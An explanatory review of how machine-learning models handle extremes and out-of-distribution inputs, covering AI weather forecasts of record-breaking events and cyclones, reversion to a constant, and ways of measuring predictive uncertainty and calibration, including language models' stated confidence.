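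Conditional means vary less than outcomes, because they leave out whatever the inputs cannot predict. Suppose that forecasts and outcomes are jointly normal (both follow bell curves, and the relation between them is a straight line) and that the model explains 64% of the variance in outcomes. The correlation between forecast and outcome is then √0.64 = 0.8. Regression to the mean brings in one factor of 0.8. The standard deviation of the forecasts is also only 0.8 times that of the outcomes, which brings in another. For outcomes at a distance d above average,

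average forecast = 0.8 × 0.8 × d = 0.64d above average

Outcomes 30 units above average therefore had forecasts that averaged 19.2 units above, a shortfall of 10.8. The shortfall grows in proportion to the distance from average, so for outcomes 40 units above average it is 14.4.

These forecasts are still unbiased for anyone who uses them. On days when the model forecasts 19.2 above average, the outcomes average 19.2 above. The shortfall appears only when someone groups the days by outcome, and nobody knows the outcome when the forecast is made. A developer checking a model for bias should therefore group cases by forecast.

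Removing the shortfall would make the forecasts less accurate overall. If the developer divided every forecast's distance from average by 0.64, days with outcomes 30 above average would have forecasts averaging 30 above. But on days when the new forecast was 30 above average, the outcome would average only 19.2 above, and the mean squared error over all days would rise by 56%.

Forecasts of the conditional mean also exceed high thresholds less often than outcomes do. If outcomes have a standard deviation of 15 units, 2.3% of them are more than 30 units above average, but only 0.6% of the forecasts are. Someone deciding whether to issue a heat warning therefore needs the probability of exceeding the threshold as well as the mean. When the forecast is 19.2 units above average and the remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of 9 units, the outcome has about a 12% chance of being more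 than 30 units above average.

### Record-breaking weather

In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast from Google DeepMind, Pangu-Weather from Huawei, and Fuxi on weather outside the range of their training data. All three AI models learned from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model. The researchers compared them with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which calculates the weather from physical equations.

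A temperature counted as a heat record if it was higher than anything in ERA5 for the same grid cell and calendar month from 1979 to 2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records over land outside Antarctica, along with 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. There were far fewer weather events than records. One heatwave can set records in many neighbouring cells, and a cell could break the same record repeatedly because the researchers did not update the records after 2017.

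Across all weather in 2020, GraphCast and Fuxi had lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times (how far ahead a forecast looks). For record-breaking weather, however, HRES outperformed all three AI models on heat, cold and wind at almost every lead time. The results for 2018 were similar. The AI models forecast too few records, and their forecasts were too cool for heat records and too warm for cold records. These biases grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models behave as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme values in their training data.

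Correct shrinkage would also produce too few forecast records and a bias that grows in a straight line. The slope of that line is more informative, because the error would grow by a full degree for each degree above the old record under a hard cap, and by 0.36 degrees for the ideal forecasts in the example above. Shrinkage alone also doesn't easily explain the results at different lead times. A conditional mean should shrink least a day or two ahead, when the weather is most predictable, but the AI models were furthest behind HRES at those lead times.

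A lack of examples may not be the full explanation either. The version of GraphCast tested on 2020 was trained on data through 2019, so some of the 2020 "records" may have been within the range of its training data.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Judging forecasts only on cases that turned out to be extreme favours forecasters who exaggerate, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. Someone who predicted a record every day, for instance, would never miss one. The stretched forecasts in the example above would look unbiased on outcomes 30 units above average, even though their mean squared error over all cases is 56% higher.

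Zhang and colleagues checked for this problem by measuring errors on all weather, where an exaggerating model would do badly. The models' errors were of similar size. They also measured precision (the share of forecast records that occurred) and recall (the share of actual records that the model forecast). To avoid favouring models that forecast more extremes, they shifted each model's forecasts up and down by multiples of their standard deviation and compared the resulting trade-offs between precision and recall. HRES had better precision at the same recall.

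Their most informative check selected cases by forecast instead of outcome. In cases where both HRES and an operational version of GraphCast forecast a record, HRES again had the lower error. Correct shrinkage cannot easily explain this result. A conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error for every input, so it should also have the lowest on any set of cases selected using information available in advance. Either GraphCast fell short of the ideal conditional mean in these cases, or HRES had better information, perhaps from its finer grid. The test even favored GraphCast, because its developers had fine-tuned the operational version on data from 2016 to 2021, which included the test year.

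### Forecasts that give probabilities

The three AI models in the record study are deterministic, so each gives a single forecast. *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) quotes Leonardo Olivetti of Uppsala University, who was not involved in the study, calling them an "older generation". Newer AI models produce an ensemble, a set of possible futures that forecasters can use to estimate probabilities. If an ensemble's temperatures are centred on 39 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C, it gives a 16% chance of breaking a 40 °C record, even though its average is below the record.

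Two replies in October 2026 argued that the original comparison was unfair to AI. Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, pointed out that even an ideal conditional mean would underpredict observed records, and by more when the record was broken by a larger margin. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, added that HRES follows one possible course of the weather, so it keeps extremes that an average smooths away.

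That difference is not enough to explain why HRES did better on records. Suppose HRES were a random draw from the correct distribution of possible outcomes. In the earlier example, when the outcome was 30 above average, the draw would average 19.2 above, like the conditional mean, because it shares only the predictable part of the weather with the outcome. Its typical error in those cases would be 15.8 units, compared with 13.0 for the conditional mean. To do better, HRES must have used information better than the AI models or systematically forecast stronger extremes.

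There is some evidence for each. The check on cases selected by forecast suggests that HRES made better use of information. But Van Velthoven and colleagues cite research in which deterministic AI forecasts often contained more information about extremes than HRES after both were statistically recalibrated in the same way. They also reexamined the 2020 forecasts and found that changing only the dataset used as the truth could reverse the models' ranking.

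Comparing ensembles with ensembles avoids much of this problem. Wessel and colleagues did this for heat over land in 2022, testing two AI models, GenCast and FGN (also called WeatherNext 2), against the European Centre's physics ensemble. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower is better. For heat records three days ahead, FGN scored 24% lower than the physics ensemble and GenCast 21% lower. Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN and 11–21% for GenCast.

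A statistically corrected version of the physics ensemble illustrates the forecaster's dilemma. It missed only 9–16% of records, about as few as the AI models did, but it forecast roughly 1.4 records for every one that occurred. Its Brier score was only 14% better than the uncorrected ensemble's.

Van Velthoven and colleagues compared four AI ensembles with the same physics ensemble. The AI ensembles forecast heat and cold records better at almost every lead time and record-breaking margin. Their advantage grew with the margin for heat, but for wind it shrank at larger margins and longer lead times. In the other reply, Wessel and colleagues found that the physics ensemble forecast too few heat records, while Van Velthoven and colleagues found that it forecast too many of the most extreme ones. The two groups checked the forecasts against different datasets and looked at different margins,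 so both results could be right.

In June 2026, Zhang's group said it was testing probabilistic models and suspected they would have similar trouble extrapolating (Dumé, 2026, *Physics-based models still beat AI for predicting extreme weather events*). The October results count against that suspicion for temperature records, at least in the one year tested in both replies.

### Training without the strongest cyclones

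Record studies cannot fully control which events were in a model's training data. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this by removing strong storms from the data. A gray swan is an event that is physically possible but absent from the historical record. The researchers trained FourCastNet, a deterministic AI model, on several versions of ERA5 from 1979 to 2015. One version left out every moment when the lowest sea-level pressure in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals (hPa). Because lower pressure means a stronger storm, this removed roughly all cyclones of Category 3 to 5. As a control, another version left out the same amount of data at random but kept all the strong cyclones.

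The researchers trained each version five times and tested it on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with central pressures below 970 hPa. The model trained on all the data and the control both forecast the storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the model trained without strong cyclones, storms intensified at first, but then slowed sharply near 988 hPa and barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from a storm already stronger than the cutoff, this model predicted weakening. It was about as accurate as the other versions on ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and cyclone tracks, so an average score would not have revealed the problem.

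This experiment is better evidence of a failure to extrapolate than the record study. All versions of the model had the same design and loss, and the control shows that having less data was not the cause. However, the experiment may exaggerate the failure. Leaving out strong storms also removed the moments when moderate storms became strong, so every remaining tropical storm stopped strengthening before it reached 988 hPa. The model may have learned that storms stop strengthening there. A real record contains few storms near its limit, so a model trained on it would learn this false pattern less strongly.

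The model could apply some of what it learned in one ocean to another, but only between storms that work in the same way. Versions trained without strong cyclones from just one region, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific, still forecast intensification for every test storm in that region, and many of their forecasts went well below 970 hPa. The version trained without strong Pacific storms matched the fully trained model on 3 of 13 Pacific cyclones. Pressures below 988 hPa were also common in the training data outside the tropics, but they did not help with tropical cyclones. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy in a different way, and their winds are less closely tied to their central pressure.

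### Extremes that have happened elsewhere

The same idea may explain how AI models forecast Dubai's rain in April 2024, which was about twice the largest amount in the training data for the region. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) reports that GraphCast and AIFS, another AI model, forecast the rain up to eight days ahead. The review describes an explanation called translocation, in which a model applies what it learned from similar events in other regions. An event can therefore be a local record without being new to a global model. The records in the study by Zhang and colleagues are also local, so many of them may have had close equivalents elsewhere in the training data. The study did not include rainfall records because rainfall in ERA5 has large regional biases.

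Rarity alone is also a poor guide to where AI forecasts fail. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared Pangu-Weather with the European Centre's physics model on the tracks of 104 typhoons.

| Type of track | Typhoons | Pangu-Weather's error compared with the physics model's |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83 | 13.5% smaller |
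| Sudden turn | 14 | 9.4% larger |
| Loop | 7 | 32.9% smaller |

Pangu-Weather had its largest advantage on looping typhoons, even though they were the rarest. The researchers attribute its difficulty predicting sudden turns to poor forecasts of the storm's inner structure, which affects the track more when the surrounding winds are weak. These differences are uncertain because the two unusual groups contained only 14 and 7 storms.

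### Better tracks but weak winds

Newer models have improved more at forecasting where a cyclone will go than how strong it will be. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN on 178 tropical cyclones, 125 from 2021–2023 and 53 from 2025. For storms that enough members of every ensemble detected, they measured how much probability each ensemble assigned to the storm's actual positions. On the 41 of these storms from 2025, FGN did better than the European Centre's physics ensemble about 90% of the time, and GenCast did better 78% of the time. For the earlier storms, the figures were 68% for GenCast and 58% for FourCastNet 3, using versions trained only on ERA5.

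Chalumeau and colleagues cite another benchmark, TCBench, in which an American physics ensemble predicted tracks better than the AI ensembles it was compared with.

Peak winds were still too weak in FGN and GenCast, especially at shorter lead times. Averaging across ensemble members can't have caused this, because the researchers took the strongest wind in each member before averaging. The choice of storms could explain part of the shortfall, since all of them had reached hurricane strength and even an ideal ensemble would on average underpredict storms selected for their strength. But the physics ensemble's average peak wind for the same storms stayed within 10% of the reference.

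The training data may be responsible for much of the rest. ERA5 underestimates the strongest cyclone winds by more than either AI model does. Both models were later fine-tuned on the European Centre's operational data, which has stronger winds, but their forecast intensities remained close to ERA5's. A model trained on outcomes recorded as too mild could produce forecasts that are too mild even without shrinkage or a failure to extrapolate. Chalumeau and colleagues note that the resemblance to ERA5 does not prove that ERA5 caused the weak winds in the forecasts.

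Although the storms in FGN and GenCast were too weak, the models largely reproduced the relation between wind and pressure. The rank correlation between a storm's strongest wind and its lowest pressure was −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, compared with −0.88 in the reference data.

### Reversion to a constant

The cyclone model trained without strong storms stalled near the strongest ones it had seen. Some neural networks instead return to the middle of their training data when an input is unfamiliar. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs often approach what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the single output that would minimise the average training loss if the network had to ignore its input:

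optimal constant solution = the value c that minimises [loss(c, y₁) + loss(c, y₂) + … + loss(c, yₙ)] ÷ n

If a model had to give the same prediction for every input, the prediction that minimized squared error would be the average outcome in the training data. For a classifier trained in the usual way, the best constant prediction would be the frequency of each class. Suppose a network estimates people's ages from photographs and the average age in its training data is 35. A photograph of a 90-year-old in a strange style may show the person's age as clearly as any other, but the network's estimate could still drift towards 35. Correct shrinkage would not cause this drift, because the photograph still contains the information needed for a good estimate.

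Kang and colleagues propose that predictions move toward the average because unfamiliar inputs produce smaller signals inside the network. Each layer multiplies the signals it receives by a matrix of weights and adds constants called biases. Training tunes the weights to a small set of patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns less well, so multiplying by the weights produces a smaller signal, and this shrinkage accumulates from layer to layer. The final output therefore depends mostly on the biases. In the trained networks the researchers examined, the biases alone produced something close to the optimal constant solution, which is the single output that minimizes average loss on the training data. They also proved, for a simplified type of network, that signals from unfamiliar inputs can shrink in this way.

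They tested the pattern on eight datasets, including photographs, drawings, skin images and product reviews. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a separate classifier to tell it apart from the training data. For three loss functions, the easier the test set was to tell apart, the closer the network's outputs were to the constant. Some of these networks predicted a variance along with a mean, and the predicted variance grew on unfamiliar inputs, which would not happen if the outputs simply shrank towards zero.

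The evidence from the product reviews is weaker. To make the shift larger, the researchers kept only the new reviews that the model had classified wrongly. Models tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection would bring the average output closer to the constant even without reversion.

Kang and colleagues also report two exceptions. Adversarial images, which are altered to fool a network, produced larger internal signals than normal images and moved the outputs further from the constant. A network that estimated age from faces reverted as expected when the images were blurred, but scattered bright and dark pixels made it predict higher ages. The researchers suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can therefore push a prediction away from the average if it contains a strong version of a learned feature.

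When reversion occurs, a developer can choose what the network reverts to. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for naming the right class out of ten, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. Always naming the same class earns an average of 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 over the training data, so declining has the highest average reward. As the researchers added noise to the images, the network declined more often. A standard classifier almost never declined, because declining was never the correct label in its training data.

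### Simulated extremes as training data

If the problem is a lack of extreme examples, simulated ones might help. Zhang and colleagues suggest adding extremes from physical climate models to the training data. The cyclone experiment supports part of this idea, because FourCastNet forecast Category 5 storms much better when its training data included strong cyclones. But those cyclones were real, and simulated storms will help only if they develop as real ones do.

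Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, search for small changes to the initial weather that would turn an ordinary storm into an extreme one. They use a forecasting model that combines physics with machine learning and can calculate how each initial change affects the result. Hurricane Fiona moved north to Canada in 2022. In the altered version, it turned west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure fell to 919 hPa, compared with 940 for Sandy. The method gives no probability for such a storm, and none of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced anything like it. The model's grid was also too coarse to represent the hurricane's core.

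Another approach is to train a generative model on a short record of local storms. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026) trained one, StormGen, on ten years of rainfall in southeast Texas (*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*). In one test, they removed the most extreme combinations of duration and intensity from the training data, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the first hours of a removed storm, StormGen produced continuations more extreme than any storm in its training data. For a typical storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak intensity.

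StormGen had an easier task than the model in the cyclone experiment, which is why the two results seem to conflict. The researchers told StormGen to produce an extreme storm, whereas a forecasting model has to predict from the current weather whether one is coming. They advise treating the generated storms as scenarios, not as extra years of data.

Training data also need to reflect how common extremes are. If simulations make extremes too common in the data, the resulting label shift will cause the model to overpredict them in use. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) generated extremes while keeping track of their probabilities. They trained an AI model on 100 years of weather from PlaSim, a simplified physical climate model. They ran 400 PlaSim simulations side by side, pausing them at intervals so that the AI model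 could forecast which were heading towards a heatwave. They copied those simulations, stopped others, and used weights to correct the probabilities for this selection.

The 400 simulations guided by the AI model gave accurate frequencies even for heatwaves expected once in 50,000 years, while 400 ordinary simulations were reliable only up to about once in 50 years. When the AI model generated the weather by itself, its frequencies were already wrong for heatwaves expected once in a few decades. It could still help find extremes because it only had to rank the simulations, while PlaSim's equations produced the weather. Lancelin and colleagues propose using the resulting heatwaves to train and test other AI models. But the frequencies are those of PlaSim's simplified climate, and the study did not examine how closely they match real frequencies.

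## How a model's uncertainty about one prediction is measured

A developer deciding whether to trust a particular prediction needs a score for that prediction alone. Some scores use only the model's output, while others compare several models or measure how far the input lies from the training data. Scores can be used to find wrong predictions or to find out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike anything in the training data. A score that works well for one purpose may work badly for the other, because an unfamiliar photograph may be easy to classify and a familiar but blurred one may be hard.

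### The highest class probability

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with a function called softmax:

probability of class k = e^(logit of class k) ÷ (the sum of e^(logit) over all classes)

The simplest score is the highest of these probabilities, often called the model's confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested how well confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. They measured this by the AUROC, which here is the chance that a correct prediction has higher confidence than a wrong one. It was 0.97 for a network that reads handwritten digits. For networks that classify small photographs, it was 0.93 with 10 classes (the CIFAR-10 dataset) and 0.87 with 100 classes (CIFAR-100).

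Confidence also separated CIFAR-10 photographs from unfamiliar photographs of scenes, with an AUROC of 0.95. It did much worse when the unfamiliar inputs were closer to the training data. For a model trained to label parts of speech in newspaper text, the AUROC for telling newspaper text from blog posts was only 0.61.

The probabilities are more reliable for ranking predictions than for estimating how likely each one is to be correct. The digit network's average confidence was 86% on predictions it got wrong and 91% on random noise. Even the ranking is less useful than an AUROC of 0.97 suggests, because only 1.7% of the network's predictions were wrong. On average across possible thresholds, about half of the predictions flagged for low confidence were correct.

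Softmax gives the classes a network was trained on probabilities that add up to 100%, whatever the input. A network trained only on cats and dogs will therefore classify an aeroplane as one or the other, with about 95% confidence if one logit exceeds the other by 3. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (2020) explains that the probabilities from a single network with fixed parameters also reflect only noise in the outcome. A predicted risk of 30% looks the same whether it is based on 10 past patients or 1,000.

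### Temperature scaling

The usual measure of how far confidence differs from accuracy is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, such as 80–90%, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = sum over bins of (the bin's share of predictions) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017), a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.5% on CIFAR-100. One likely cause is that logits keep growing more extreme late in training, which also weakens the effect of example weights.

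Temperature scaling corrects this by dividing every logit by the same number T before applying softmax. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on labelled cases held out from training. With two classes and a gap of 4 between their logits, the confidence is 98%. Setting T to 2 halves the gap and lowers the confidence to 88%. The largest logit is still the largest, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change. On CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the network's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. A correction with thousands of parameters increased it to 25.5% because it overfitted the held-out cases.

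Temperature scaling adds little information about which predictions are wrong. With two classes, it does not change the order of predictions by confidence, so the AUROC for finding errors stays the same. It also assumes that the held-out cases come from the same distribution as the cases in use. If accuracy falls after deployment, the T fitted on the held-out cases may be far too small.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

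An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same task, usually from different random starting points. Their predictions should be similar where the training data determine the answer, but may differ where the data are consistent with several answers.

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. For probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it equals −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …), so it is 0 bits for a certain prediction and 1 bit for a 50/50 one. An ensemble's total entropy splits into two parts:

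entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + disagreement

The first part estimates outcome noise and the second estimates model uncertainty. This is analogous to splitting variance into the average of q(1 − q) and the variance of q. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) credits the formal use of the two-part split in machine learning to Depeweg and colleagues in 2018.

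Two ensembles with two members each show why the split is useful:

| | Both members give 50/50 | One gives 99/1, the other 1/99 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Total entropy | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| Average member entropy | 1.00 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Disagreement | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

The average prediction is the same, but only the second ensemble shows model uncertainty. Both members of the first give the outcome a 50% probability, so more data of the same kind would probably not help. The members of the second make opposite predictions with near certainty, so at least one must be badly wrong, and a label for this case would be informative. *Looking at the posterior* (2022) shows that the disagreement term equals the expected information from the label about the model's parameters, which makes the term useful for choosing which cases to label.

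The score fails when the members share a mistake. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) notes that the disagreement term vanishes when members agree, whether or not they are right. Ten networks trained on the Waterbirds photographs would probably all learn to rely on the background. They could then agree, with high confidence, that a waterbird on land is a landbird.

### Bayesian methods and Gaussian processes

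A Bayesian method weights many possible values of the model's parameters by how well they fit both the data and some prior assumptions. The weighted set is called the posterior. The prediction is an average over the posterior, and the entropy split is the same as for an ensemble, with random draws from the posterior replacing the ensemble members.

Large networks have too many parameters for an exact calculation, so developers approximate it. Monte Carlo dropout repeats the prediction many times, switching off a different random selection of units each time, and measures how much the results vary. Variational inference fits a simpler distribution, often a separate bell curve for each parameter. Treating only the last layer this way takes less computation, but every draw then uses the same features from the earlier layers.

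A Gaussian process instead starts from a measure of similarity between inputs and assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs. With a single training example and no noise,

remaining variance = prior variance × (1 − similarity²)

An input with a similarity of 0.9 to the example keeps 19% of its prior variance, while one with a similarity of 0.1 keeps 99%. Uncertainty therefore rises as inputs become less similar to the training data, provided that the similarity measure is a good one. Raw pixels are a poor measure of whether two photographs show similar things, so developers often compare a network's features instead. The Gaussian process then cannot detect any difference that the features leave out. The time needed for exact calculations also grows with the cube of the number of training examples, which makes them impractical for large datasets.

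Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection to using model uncertainty to find unfamiliar inputs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. With enough data about the known classes, the posterior narrows to almost a single setting of the parameters. Model uncertainty then nearly disappears for every input, including inputs from classes the model has never seen. In an experiment with a Bayesian last layer that classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection of unfamiliar images got worse as the training data grew.

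This objection applies to models with a fixed set of parameters. A Gaussian process whose similarity measure falls to zero with distance stays uncertain far from its training data, no matter how many familiar examples that data contains.

### Distance from the training data

Distance-based scores measure directly how unusual an input is. They usually work on the features in a network's second-to-last layer. The common Mahalanobis distance compares an input's features f with the average features μ of each training class:

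squared distance to class c = (f − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_c)ᵀ

Here Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the features vary within classes. The score is the smallest distance to any class. If the features are uncorrelated, the formula divides each difference by that feature's standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up. A difference of 6 adds 4 to the sum for a feature with a standard deviation of 3, and 36 for one with a standard deviation of 1.

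The weakness lies in the features, because a network learns only those that help to separate its training classes. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Separating the training classes had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its features for the two were similar.

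Even when the features contain the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, a distance computed over all feature directions can obscure it with irrelevant differences. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the AUROC of four ImageNet models by over 10 percentage points on average. But finding those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images, and directions that improved detection of one kind of unfamiliar image often made detection of another kind worse.

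Confidence scores did not reliably separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones when Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet models. Thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, over 60% of unfamiliar ones. Familiar images containing several objects often had low confidence scores because more than one label could be right.

A high pass rate is not always a problem, however. In one text experiment by Li and colleagues, over 95% of examples from a second dataset passed as familiar, but that dataset used the same three labels as the training data, so the model may have classified many of them correctly. They argue that a model should often handle a mild change instead of flagging it. Training a network to be uncertain on unusual images improved detection in most of their tests, but it lowered accuracy by over 10% on altered versions of familiar images.

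The best score depends on what it is meant to detect. *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs* (2024) found that feature distance was better at detecting unfamiliar inputs, while confidence was better at detecting wrong predictions.

### Confidence far from the data

Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that such networks can become almost certain about inputs nothing like their training data.

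The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, within each of which every logit is a linear function of the input. An input multiplied by larger and larger numbers eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between any two logits changes at a constant rate, so one class's lead grows without limit. With two classes and a lead that grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence is 99.3% when the lead reaches 5 and 99.995% when it reaches 10, which takes another 10 units. Temperature scaling with T = 2 only doubles the distance needed to reach the same confidence.

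Changing the model can prevent this. Hein and colleagues showed that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular points, give roughly equal probabilities to all classes far from their data. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that a ReLU network with a suitably designed extra class can assign inputs far from the data to that class.

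These proofs are compatible with the finding by Kang and colleagues that outputs often revert to a cautious constant on unfamiliar inputs, because the two results concern different kinds of unfamiliarity. Hein and colleagues made the input larger without limit, which eventually makes the signals inside the network larger too. Kang and colleagues mostly changed the content of images, whose pixel values have a fixed range, and the internal signals became smaller. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images because of this fixed range. The theorem is more relevant to measurements with no upper limit, such as a blood test result, which could be a thousand times too large if entered in the wrong units.

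Confidence on unfamiliar inputs also falls only part of the way to the cautious constant. The CIFAR-10 network tested by Hendrycks and Gimpel had an average confidence of 72% on photographs of scenes, although the cautious constant for ten equally common classes would be 10%. Individual inputs can also receive high confidence even when the average is low. Li and colleagues found a class of striped textures on which ImageNet models were as confident as on familiar images.

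### How the scores change under shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of these scores under distribution shift. They damaged the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. In Criteo, a dataset of online advertisements, they randomly replaced some of the input categories. The table gives the median ECE across the shifted datasets and, for images, the upper quartile, which a quarter of the shifted datasets exceeded.

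| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | Criteo, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 12.7% | 28.8% | 10.2% | 16.4% | 9.7% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9% | 18.0% | 7.2% | 12.9% | 11.3% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 3.4% | 17.4% | 4.3% | 10.9% | 8.5% |
| Ensemble of 10 | 3.7% | 11.0% | 3.2% | 5.3% | 10.0% |

Every method became less well calibrated as the shift grew. Temperature scaling still helped on images, but much less when they were severely damaged, and on Criteo it was worse than no correction. Ensembles degraded least on images. Extra parameters alone did not explain their advantage, since doubling the width of a single network did not improve its calibration under larger shifts. Most of the gain came from the first five members, though even five needed about five times as much computing and storage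 as one.

Variational inference worked best on handwritten digits but was hard to apply to larger tasks. A Gaussian process on the last layer did no better on CIFAR-10 than the other last-layer methods. Ensembles did best on a mixture of DNA from familiar and unfamiliar bacteria, but fewer than 65% of their predictions with at least 90% confidence were right.

Newer pretrained models still have this problem. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into features, on satellite and aerial photographs. They kept each encoder fixed and trained only a small classifier on its features. On two datasets where every encoder received the same colour bands, ECE on clear images was 2.3% for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 2.4% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Under simulated cloud at the third level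 of severity, ECE rose to 44% for the first group and 25% for the second, so more specialised pretraining did not improve calibration.

In the same study, neither temperature scaling nor ensembles offset the damage. The ensembles may have done worse than in the 2019 comparison because their members shared a fixed encoder and could differ only in how they used its features. A Gaussian process roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

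Results from other fields are similar. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested systems that locate objects around a car. When the researchers corrupted the sensor data, ordinary recalibration lost almost all its benefit, while calibration that also accounted for how much training data lay near each detection did better. In *Uncertainty Estimation via Hyperspherical Confidence Mapping* (2026), ensembles reacted only partly to strong noise in six small datasets, and Monte Carlo dropout hardly reacted. The paper was written to promote a rival method, but its result suggests that dropout's good scores in 2019 may not carry over to other kinds of shift.

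### The confidence language models state

A language model can state its confidence in words or numbers when asked, even if the company that runs it does not reveal its internal probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. Each model gave an answer and the probability that it was right. The paper scored these probabilities with the Brier score, as in the weather comparisons, so lower is better.

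They reported that five models scored worse than a guesser who always gives 25% confidence, whose Brier score is 0.1875. This comparison is harsh because the Brier score depends on accuracy as well as calibration. A model that was right 55% of the time and always gave 55% confidence would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.2475. A fairer baseline for each model is a(1 − a), the score it would get by always giving its own overall accuracy, a, as its confidence.

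| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

By this standard, the stated confidence of the better models was informative, and only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was clearly worse than its baseline. On questions that nobody could answer without having seen a particular object or event, the models' stated confidence tended to be 25%, which was often too low.

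Unsolved mathematical problems are a harder test because their solutions can't be in any model's training data. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chance of resolving each of 87 open conjectures. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only 9 conjectures (10%). The estimates were still useful for ranking the conjectures. The model resolved 2 of the 42 that it rated at 50–59% and 3 of the 8 that it rated at 80–89%. The AUROC was 0.71, but this figure is imprecise because there were only 9 successes.

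High confidence in wrong answers is also common on tasks where models search for information. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies, and 72% of their wrong answers came with a stated confidence of at least 80%. The share fell to about 50% after a provisional review of which answers were really wrong.

Some small models give no useful signal of whether an answer is right. According to *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that Apple runs on its devices stated about 99% confidence throughout the test. The AUROC for telling its right answers from its wrong ones was 0.47, where 0.5 is chance level, and three other small models scored between 0.47 and 0.52.

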